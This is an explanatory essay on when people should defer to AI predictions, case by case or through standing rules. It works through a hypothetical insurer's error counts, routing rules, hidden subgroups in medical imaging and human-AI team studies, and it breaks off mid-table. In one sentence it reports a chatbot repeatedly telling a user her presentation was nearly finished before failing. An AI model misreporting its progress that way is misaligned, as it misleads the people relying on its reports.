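# Instance-level and policy-level deference: deciding when people should rely on AI predictions

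## Following one prediction and setting a rule for a whole category

Doctors, lenders and insurers increasingly have predictions from artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they decide whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay. A prediction here is an answer to a question about a case, given when the person deciding does not yet know the correct answer. It can be about the present, such as whether a tumour is there, as well as the future. A person defers to the AI when they let its answer settle the question.

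Instance-level deference means choosing whether to accept the AI's answer on one case, based on what the person knows about that case. A radiologist does this when accepting the software's answer after looking at a scan. Policy-level deference means setting a standing rule, before the cases arrive, about who decides a whole category of them. A hospital does this when it has software read every routine chest X-ray. Someone can consistently believe that the AI should decide a whole category of cases and that it got the last one wrong.

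### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer approves or refuses 10,000 claims a year. Its staff decide 88% of claims correctly, and its AI decides 92% correctly. The insurer would make 1,200 errors a year if staff decided every claim and 800 if the AI did. For simplicity, this count treats a wrongly refused claim as no worse than a wrongly paid one, though claimants would dispute that.

A task category is a set of cases handled under the same rule. Here the category is all 10,000 claims, though the insurer could also separate routine claims from unusual ones. The default is who decides a claim in the category when nobody intervenes: the AI, a person, or a person with the AI's advice. An override occurs when a person replaces the AI's answer on a claim where the default was to follow it. A routing rule sends each claim to the AI or to a person based on a measured feature, such as the AI's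 stated confidence.

The claims handler with a file open and the manager who writes the rule are in quite different positions:

| | Instance-level deference | Policy-level deference |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The handler of the claim | A manager, a board or a regulator |
| When | After the claim arrives, often after the AI has answered | Before the claims arrive |
| With what information | The file, the AI's answer and any explanation of it | Error rates on past claims, volumes and costs |
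| Measure of success | Following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | Total errors and harm across the category, compared with other rules |

The measures of success can conflict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. By that standard, someone who accepts everything a very accurate system suggests is only complying, however good the results. If that person handled the insurer's claims, they would make 800 errors a year where their colleagues would make 1,200. All 800 would count as over-reliance, but the manager would still prefer that result because it means 400 fewer errors.

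*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats telling good advice from bad as a separate problem. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer AI advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the versions of the advice differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they spotted its mistakes. When an AI is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance. An organisation can get that kind of gain by setting a rule to follow the AI, without anyone judging each prediction.

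Research on policy-level deference starts with who or what has the authority to decide, rather than with how people respond to advice. For example, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) examines how an organisation should divide decisions between AI recommendations and independently validated processes, regardless of what its employees think of the recommendations.

### What 92% means for the claim on the desk

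The 92% is an average over a year's claims. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims are bad and should be refused, and that the AI's 800 errors split evenly, so it approves 400 bad claims and refuses 400 good ones. It approves 9,000 claims in all, 8,600 of them correctly (95.6%), and refuses 1,000, 600 of them correctly (60%). Before the AI answers, the handler's best estimate of the chance that it will get the next claim right is 92%. Once the handler sees a refusal, even before opening the file, that estimate drops to 60%.

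None of this shows that the handler should reverse the refusal. Staff may do worse than 60% on those same claims, and we also can't tell from their overall 88% whether they do.

A stated confidence for each claim would help, provided the AI is calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. But calibration alone is not enough. An AI that attached "92%" to all 10,000 claims would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the handler find the 800 wrong answers.

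Philosophers disagree about how far people should defer to AI. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that users should weigh an AI's output together with other reasons. They should defer by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Lange rejects the conclusion of the track-record argument. Under that argument, people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of an authority that reliably outperforms them, because mixing in their own judgement risks lowering their accuracy.

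The track-record argument seems much stronger for rules than for single claims. Before any claim comes in, an insurer can define which kinds of claims the AI has been validated on and test it for bias. But the insurer can't know in advance that one claimant's letter, which nobody scanned for the AI, explains the odd date on the invoice. A defender of the track record can reply that people find such special reasons far too easily. That is an empirical question, and how much freedom staff should have to override the AI depends on the answer.

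People seem to carry their general opinion of an AI into individual cases. In *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026), 240 participants decided, case by case, whether to classify a person's income themselves or leave it to an AI. Their prior beliefs about the AI and their own ability anchored their judgements of individual cases, even when they received information about the data or the AI's performance. They also rated the AI more highly on individual cases than in general, but this difference disappeared when they saw how the AI performed. The study was exploratory, and these shifts in judgement affected whether participants delegated a case more than they affected how well the person and AI performed together.

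### What one bad mistake means for the rule

The inference from a single claim to the rule is just as weak. An AI that is right on 92% of claims makes about 15 errors a week at this insurer, and some of them will look absurd. Suppose the manager thinks the AI is ten times more likely to be right 92% of the time than 85% of the time, which would make it worse than the staff. An error is about 1.9 times as probable if the AI's accuracy is 85% (0.15 divided by 0.08), so one error cuts the odds from 10 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1. Eight correct claims would bring the odds back to about 10 to 1, but nobody forwards correct claims to the manager.

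The kind of mistake an AI makes can matter more than the fact that it made one. If it misread a date on one claim because it misreads every date in one hospital's format, the same fault affects every claim that uses that format, and the manager should review the rule that day.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines how experienced trivia players reacted to AI mistakes in a quiz tournament where AI teammates could answer on the team's behalf. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI for the rest of the game. This may not have been an overreaction, because the players began with no information about the AIs and a game had only twenty questions of this type, so one error was a larger share of the evidence than it would be for the insurer. The researchers estimate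 that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on.

However, their timing was poor, with only 9% of muting decisions made at the best moment. In 73%, they muted a bad AI too late. In the other 18%, they muted a useful AI too early, and these errors were larger, at almost ten questions on average.

Other evidence is also mixed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes trust in automation as quick to disappear after unexpected errors. But *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that some people kept using AI as before after serious failures, as long as they felt it had given them more control over their lives. One woman kept using a chatbot that had repeatedly assured her that her presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She weighed the failure against what the chatbot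 had done for her before, which is reasonable but is not an estimate of how often it fails.

### Handing over a case and adopting an answer

Researchers use the word "reliance" for two acts that happen at different times. A claims handler can hand a case over to the AI before seeing its answer, or can read the answer alongside the file and then adopt it. In the second case, the handler has more information to decide with. In the figures above, the AI's decision to refuse the claim was enough by itself to lower the chance that the AI was right from 92% to 60%.

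Handing a decision to an AI and adopting its answer can each happen in a single case or as a policy. A claims handler can hand over one claim on a busy afternoon without setting a rule for others. An insurer can also make it the default that a person decides each claim with AI advice. Under that policy, people might make 10,000 separate decisions about whether to adopt the AI's answer.

In the quiz tournament, the same players made both kinds of decision, 387 about whether to let an AI answer unseen and 1,440 about whether to take its suggestions. Players who muted an AI stopped it from answering for the team but still saw its suggestions in the later, collaborative part of the game, so they could use its knowledge even if they distrusted its timing. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed fewer than 4% of their chances to take a correct suggestion, and that AI misled them in fewer than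 2% of the cases where it could have. The teams' own first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by picking, with hindsight, the better AI on each question. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the accuracy figures are dated, though the players' habits may not be.

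Most experiments on reliance concern adoption only. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies, counted 131 sequences of interaction between people and AI. In 67 of them, the AI's prediction appeared together with the problem, and in 28 it appeared after the person's own first guess. People could delegate in only nine. This research offers little help to a manager who wants to know how staff will behave when they can hand claims to the AI without looking at them, and results about adoption do not transfer directly to delegation.

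Harvey and De Baets (2024), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, traced a contradiction in forecasting research to the difference between choosing a forecast and using one as advice. Feedback on outcomes had shifted people's preference from algorithms to human judgement when they forecast from a set of cues, but had appeared to do the opposite when they forecast the next values in a time series. The cue studies had asked people to choose between forecasts, while the time-series studies had given them advice to use. When Harvey and De Baets asked for a choice in the time-series task too, the contradiction disappeared. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) found a similar gap within one task. Geopolitical forecasters tended to pick advisers that combined human and algorithmic input, but their choice of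 adviser made no difference to how they revised their forecasts.

People also tend to be more willing to take advice than to give up the decision. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants used an algorithm more often when it recommended a price than when they had to outsource the pricing to it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people the same AI in three forms for a bargaining game: an advisor that proposed moves, a coach that commented on the player's own moves, and a delegate that made moves the player couldn't veto. Of the participants, 44% liked the advisor best and 19% the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise groups' total earnings, which the researchers attribute to players with the advisor or the coach altering or ignoring good proposals.

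That evidence is weak. The delegate's gain had a p-value of 0.033 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.10 after, and the human-only groups came from an earlier study. The AI also took about ten of the sixty seconds in each turn, which hampered players who wanted to read its advice before acting. But the quiz players improved on the AI's answers by looking at them first, so the two results together suggest that which approach works better depends on the task.

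The distinction between following one prediction and setting a rule for a whole category is less clear in longer tasks than in an insurance claim that ends in a single yes or no. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that delegation in longer tasks is rarely one decision, because people hand over a piece of the work, inspect the result and step back in.

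### Routing rules

A routing rule is a policy, though it can look like case-by-case judgement to claimants because some claims go to the AI and others to a person. For example, the insurer might let the AI decide whenever its stated confidence is at least 90% and send the other claims to staff. Someone set that threshold in advance for every claim, and only the AI's confidence varies from one claim to the next. If the handler who receives a claim also sees the AI's answer, they then make an instance-level decision, within the policy, about whether to rely on it.

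Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested rules of this kind for moderating online comments. Their 240 participants searched for a keyword, looked at how the AI classified comments containing it, and decided whether to trust the AI on such comments in future. The AI then acted only on comments that matched a trusted keyword. The researchers measured the rules' overall results rather than scoring single decisions, using precision, the share of flagged comments that really were toxic, and coverage, how much toxic material the rules allowed the AI to catch. The rules made the AI more precise than it was alone. The combination also beat hand-written keyword rules that used no AI, but only when the AI had been trained on comments from the same community.

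Even a person who decides case by case whether to delegate to an AI is deciding by category. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who sees some features of each case and an AI that sees others. All the cases that look identical to the person form one category. The person compares their own expected performance across that category with the AI's, and delegates either all of it or none. Whether the person or the AI ends up deciding the category, the other might have done better on some of its cases. The person cannot pick those cases out because they differ from the rest only in features the person does not see.

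## Drawing the boundaries of a task category

The insurer has so far put all 10,000 claims in one category. Suppose 9,000 of them are routine and 1,000 are unusual because they involve treatment abroad, a rare condition or missing paperwork. The AI gets 95% of the routine claims right but 65% of the unusual ones, while staff get 88% of each kind right.

| | Claims | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if staff decide |
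|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 450 | 1,080 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 350 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

The AI's overall accuracy is still 92%, and it still beats the staff if one or the other has to decide everything. But if the AI decides the routine claims and staff decide the unusual ones, errors fall from 800 to 570. (This still counts all errors equally, which matters more when choosing the default.)

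The total of 570 errors holds only if every claim is sorted correctly. If a clerk files a fifth of the unusual claims as routine, the AI decides 200 claims that should have gone to staff. It makes 70 errors on them, where staff would have made 24, so the total rises to 616. That is still much better than 800, but the manager may never notice the misfiling, because the AI's accuracy on the claims filed as routine falls only from 95% to 94.3%.

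The opposite mistake, sending a routine claim to staff, adds 0.07 expected errors, compared with 0.23 for sending an unusual claim to the AI. A clerk who is unsure which kind a claim is should give it to the AI only if the chance that it is unusual is below about 23%, the point at which the AI's expected error rate reaches the staff's 12%.

A single rule for all claims also depends on that 23%. If unusual claims grew from 10% to 30% of the total, the AI's overall accuracy would drop to 86%, below the staff's, even if the AI itself did not change. An insurer that used two categories could keep its rule, though its staff would have more work.

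The clerk must be able to tell which category a claim belongs to before anyone decides the claim. Ideally, staff would handle the claims the AI gets wrong, but nobody can identify those in advance.

### Why not split further?

Dividing the claims into fifty categories might work better than two, but it would leave fewer claims for measuring the AI's accuracy in each. Suppose the manager's audit has established the correct answer for 500 claims. Fifty equal categories would have ten of these claims each. If the AI got eight of the ten right in one category, its true accuracy there could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the manager couldn't tell whether staff, at 88%, would do better.

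*SureMap* (2024) examines this trade-off in measuring a model's performance group by group. Using the overall average as the estimate for every group is biased unless the groups are all alike, but it varies much less from sample to sample than separate estimates for small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that evaluators tend to drop very small groups or merge them under a label such as "other". Merging would work badly for the insurer, because its "other" category would probably be full of unusual claims that have little in common.

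A compromise is to pull each category's figure towards the overall average, more strongly when the category has fewer cases. In the simplest version, the weight on the category's own result is V / (V + S), where V is the variance of true accuracy between categories and S is the variance due to sampling. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across the insurer's categories, a category with eight correct predictions out of ten gets an estimate of about 85%, between its own 80% and the overall 92%. With 80 correct out of 100, the estimate is about 81%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a more elaborate form of this smoothing improved on estimating each category separately. However, smoothing overstates the AI's accuracy in a small category where it performs very badly.

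Averages can also mislead because long gaps in an AI's reliability cover more questions than short ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose supports stand for the questions an AI can answer reliably. The gaps between supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, so the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the distance over long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every gap but leaves the 80% unchanged. In Gans's model, a user who can't see where the gaps are may be right not to use the AI at all, while one who can see them still gains by using it only where the gaps are short. The insurer limits its use in this way when it gives the AI only routine claims.

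### The reference-class problem

Suppose a claims handler wants to know how likely an AI is to be right about a claim for dental work done abroad. The AI has been right on 96% of dental claims, 70% of claims for treatment abroad, and both of the two previous claims for dental work abroad. These records give three different estimates, depending on which category the handler uses.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, we must place it in a class, but the event belongs to many classes with different probabilities (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026). The problem has a metaphysical version, about whether a single event has one true probability, and an epistemic version, about which class to use.

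Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid methods can assign the same patient very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population. Checking the forecasts against more groups doesn't remove the disagreement, because, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes, two models can fit the data equally well across a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about individuals. Calibration within groups doesn't identify the right group either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate, and wouldn't need calibration within groups to guard against inconsistent interpretations of a score.

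*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities instead of discovering them. I think this dismisses the problem too quickly for the handler, who still has to choose among the three figures, but it is close to right for the manager.

 

The manager only needs a set of categories that leads to few errors, not the true probability for any one claim, and can compare candidate sets on past claims. But the choice can be arbitrary for individuals. Suppose that splitting claims by place of treatment and splitting them by size both lead to 570 errors. A small claim for treatment abroad goes to staff under one split and to the AI under the other, and the error counts give no reason to prefer either.

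### A subgroup that nobody had recorded

The manager can only compare categories that someone has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documents what can happen when a category is missed. The researchers tested an AI for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on a public set of chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of rating a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

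A radiologist who reviewed the AI's mistakes found that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether they had a drain, and 80% did. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and only 0.77 for those without. The AI had apparently learned to use the treatment as a sign of the disease.

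Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so a hospital would most want help with the untreated cases, where this AI was worst. The insurer's 95% could have the same flaw if most routine claims carried a code showing that someone had already approved the treatment.

Splitting the results by a recorded attribute, such as sex, might have misled the hospital. Earlier work had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains, which suggests that drains caused much of it and that a separate rule for each sex would have been based on the wrong attribute.

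Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subgroups:

- **Listing them in advance.** Experts label the test cases with every subgroup they think matters. On hip fractures, this showed that an AI which caught 98.1% of fractures overall caught 90.0% of subtle ones. It can't find a subgroup that nobody thinks of.
- **Reading the mistakes.** This is how the radiologist found the drains. It depends on the reader's eye, and rare subgroups are easy to miss.
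- **Clustering.** An algorithm groups cases that look similar to the AI, and people inspect the groups with many errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. The same method barely separated the known subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

Clustering may also fail because of how networks are trained. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to discard irrelevant variation between images, so their internal representations may not keep the differences an investigator needs.

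Evaluators sometimes average over a subgroup even when it is obvious. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five small open models on seven chest findings. MedGemma was the most accurate overall, at 69.8% against 62.0% for Lingshu, but it detected only 38% of 432 pneumothoraces, while Lingshu detected 67%. Two other models detected none, but their overall accuracy was only 52% and 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so their averages already showed that they were poor. The reversal between MedGemma and Lingshu is the more useful warning for someone choosing a system for one category.

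### Designing an AI for the cases it will get

So far the insurer has taken the AI as given and drawn the category boundaries to suit it. Greenwood and colleagues ask how to design the AI when a person will hand some categories over to it and keep others.

In their model, each case has a list of yes-or-no features, and each combination of features has a probability and a correct answer, which is a number. Cases that look identical to the person form a human category, the kind described earlier. Cases that look identical to the AI form a machine category. The person and the AI may see some of the same features. The loss from an answer is the square of its distance from the correct one, so being off by 4 is sixteen times as bad as being off by 1. The person hands over a human category only if the AI's average loss there is lower than their own. If they keep it, their best answer is the average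 of the correct answers in the category. If they hand it over, the AI gives each case the answer that its designer chose for that case's machine category.

The team's loss in each human category is therefore the smaller of the two losses. Its overall loss is the average of these category losses, weighted by how common each category is.

In the simplest case, the person and the AI see one feature each. Suppose a claims handler sees only whether a treatment was planned or an emergency, and the AI sees only whether the policy covers it. The four combinations are equally likely, and the correct payments, in thousands of dollars, are:

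| | Not covered | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0 | 1 |
| Emergency | 0 | 5 |

Working alone, the handler would do best to pay 0.5 for planned treatment and 2.5 for emergencies. An AI designed to be as accurate as possible on its own would pay 0 for treatment that the policy doesn't cover and 3 for treatment that it does, halfway between 1 and 5. The table compares this AI with two others:

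| | Loss on planned treatment | Loss on emergencies | Loss deciding alone | Loss with the handler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.25 | – |
| Best standalone AI (pays 0 or 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.125 |
| Best delegate (pays 0 or 5) | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
| AI designed for maximum use (pays 0 or 1.6) | 0.18 | 5.78 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

With the best standalone AI, the handler keeps planned treatment and hands over emergencies. But an AI that only receives emergencies doesn't need to compromise between 1 and 5. If it always pays 5, it is perfect on emergencies and terrible on planned treatment. Deciding alone, it is twice as bad as the standalone AI, but it cuts the team's loss to a ninth of what it was with the standalone AI. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the teams has no upper limit. In this example, replacing the 5 with ever larger numbers widens the gap indefinitely.

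If the planned row keeps its payments of 0 and 1 and the emergency row has any two payments *a* and *b*, the lowest possible team loss is the smallest of three values. The loss is 1/8 if the AI takes only emergencies, (*a* − *b*)²/8 if it takes only planned treatment, and (*a*² + (*b* − 1)²)/8 if it takes both. In this example the values are 0.125, 3.125 and 2, so the loss is lowest when the AI takes only emergencies.

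A buyer whose vendor charges per claim has reason to worry about the AI in the last row of the table. It is slightly better than the handler in both categories, so a sensible handler gives it every claim. The vendor then gets twice as much business as with the best delegate, but the team's loss is 24 times as high.

With more features, the designer has to choose which human categories the AI should take, and twenty categories allow over a million combinations. The designer can't decide on each category separately. The AI must give the same answer to every case in a machine category, so adding one human category can change its answers in all the others. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible cases. Their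 proof shows that a fast method would also find the largest set of mutually connected points in certain networks, a problem already known to be hard.

Finding the best delegate is hard in general but tractable in some settings. One is when the features are independent and the correct answer is the sum of a part that depends on the features available to the person and a part that depends on those available to the AI. Another is when either side has only a few features that the other lacks. Otherwise, a designer can build an AI for all cases, see which ones people use it for, rebuild it for those cases and repeat. One round finds the best delegate in the insurance example. In simulations with up to six features on each side, this procedure found the best delegate between 26% and 86% of the time, and its other solutions were often nearly as good.

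### Beliefs that carry over between categories

The model assumes people know whether they or the AI do better in each category. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people form such beliefs when one AI does several tasks, in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people each did 30 trials, ten each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one right.

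People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. The researchers treat this as irrational because the AI's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the next. But participants didn't know that, and success at one task is often some evidence of ability at another.

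Personality may also explain part of the effect, because people who trust AI in general will give high estimates in every task. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That test may be too strict, since it has only two observations per person and tends to understate such effects. The AI's scripted accuracy is better evidence, because participants' personalities could not affect it. For every 10 points of additional AI accuracy in the previous task, people's starting estimates in the next task were about 0.9 points higher. The effect is therefore real but small, since coming from a 90% task instead of a 30% task would raise the starting estimate by about 5 points.

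Beliefs did predict delegation, with a 10-point higher estimate associated with 18% to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. Together, the results imply that a 10-point higher estimate at the end of one task would raise a person's delegation rate at the start of the next from 50% to only about 51%.

Slow learning within a task looks like the larger problem. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction after each answer, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. At an insurer with 20 handlers, each handler would see about one unusual claim a week and might take many months to learn that the AI is much worse on those claims. Gans's model also implies that when tasks vary in many ways, people are slow to learn where an AI is reliable.

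*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), however, judged one AI agent task by task. They let it find files and plan schedules freely, but wanted to approve an email to a professor before it went out. These results are compatible because the students were responding to what the agent could do without their permission, which they could see, rather than to differences in its accuracy, which are much harder to see.

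An organisation that has measured the AI's accuracy by category can tell its staff the results. The insurer could show "right on 65% of claims like this" beside each unusual claim, so that handlers don't have to work it out from experience. Staff need to recognise the categories for this to help. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a method that finds regions where human and AI performance differ and puts them into words for the AI's users. If an algorithm finds a boundary that nobody can describe, the organisation may still be able to use it to sort cases automatically, but handlers can't learn from it when to doubt the AI.

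## Choosing the default for a category: human, AI or human with AI advice

The insurer now has two categories of claims, and each needs a default. By error counts alone, the AI should decide the routine claims and staff the unusual ones. But handlers' time costs money, and a wrong refusal may do more or less damage than a wrong payment. For each default, the manager can estimate an expected cost per claim:

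Expected cost = (share wrongly paid × cost of a wrong payment) + (share wrongly refused × cost of a wrong refusal) + cost of review

Suppose for now that all errors cost the same, and that having staff decide a claim costs $20 more than leaving it to the AI. On unusual claims, staff err 12% of the time and the AI 35%, so having staff decide avoids 0.23 errors per claim. The extra $20 is worth paying if an error costs more than about $87 (20 divided by 0.23), as most mistakes over medical bills would. On routine claims, staff err more often than the AI, so paying them to decide would add costs and errors.

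Pricing the two kinds of error separately can change the answer. Suppose a wrong payment costs $4,000, and the errors on the 1,000 unusual claims divide as follows:

| Default | Wrongly paid | Wrongly refused | Review cost | Total if a wrong refusal costs $500 | Total if a wrong refusal costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 300 | $0 | $350,000 | $800,000 |
| Staff | 100 | 20 | $20,000 | $430,000 | $460,000 |

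The AI makes almost three times as many errors, but it is the cheaper default if a wrong refusal costs less than about $786. A wrong refusal costs the insurer little unless the claimant complains, but the claimant has to pay the bill. The insurer may therefore choose the AI if it counts only its own losses, but would choose staff if it also counted the claimant's.

The table has no row for staff with AI advice because their error rate cannot be calculated from the other two. It depends on how they use the advice, which someone has to measure. They would make fewer than 120 errors if they used the AI to catch bad claims and ignored its mistaken refusals, but many more if they accepted most of its refusals.

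### Do people with AI advice beat the better of the two?

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. This is a stricter test than whether AI helps people, and it is the relevant one for a manager who could use either without the other.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In this second comparison, g was −0.27 for tasks where people chose among fixed options. It was 0.19 for tasks where they created something, such as text or images, but with only 34 results this gain was not statistically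 distinguishable from zero.

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more. Combinations gained 0.46 where people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's advice with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

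In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Again, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The second comparison uses only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most did not test the AI alone.

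In the newer experiments, AI advice improved people's performance by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. The earlier gain of 0.46 was the best argument for showing handlers the AI's advice on unusual claims. It has not clearly reappeared, so that part of the 2024 pattern is now less certain. These comparisons are exploratory, though, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

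Medical trials mostly fit the overall pattern:

- **Diagnosis, 2024.** *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unassisted group.
- **Diagnosis, 2025.** In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy was 75% with conventional resources. It was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 90%, although its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant.
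- **X-rays and melanoma, 2026.** Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 judgements in six clinical settings. Assisted clinicians scored better than unassisted ones and worse than the AI in all six. The settings come from only two earlier studies, so they are not six independent confirmations.

Khosravi and Huo cite a counterexample, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which the AI alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Because the benchmark was designed that way, a manager can't use it to estimate how common such tasks are. The quiz teams described earlier also beat their best AI, even though they knew less than it did. They did this mostly by picking the right answer from two AIs. Gor and colleagues report that only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers.

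The experiments may also underestimate what experienced staff could do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, the combination performed 0.31 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When they received both, it performed 0.30 better, though the range of plausible values included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

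When the AI alone is clearly better at a category of decisions, the evidence favours letting it decide over having people decide with its advice. When people are better, it is worth testing whether AI advice helps them. Accuracy is also only one consideration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from human-AI teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

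### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice from a good AI can make a person's decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's advice as independent of what one already knows.

In one example, one patient in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If they use separate evidence, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%. But if both rely on the same shadow on the same scan and would always agree, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's flag as independent confirmation could then treat a patient who is very likely healthy.

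Their general model has a person and an AI estimating an unknown number. The precision of a piece of evidence is one divided by its average squared error. Let *h* be the precision of the person's evidence, *a* that of the AI's, and *p* that of what was known beforehand. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The average squared errors under the three defaults are:

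- Person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- Person with AI advice: 1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The second term in the last formula is the penalty for overlap. If *p*, *h* and *a* all equal 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.5 alone. Their combined error is 0.39 if a quarter of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, but 0.53 if nine-tenths does, which is worse than either alone.

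With *p* and *h* still at 1, the best default depends on the AI's precision and the overlap:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Never | AI precision below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
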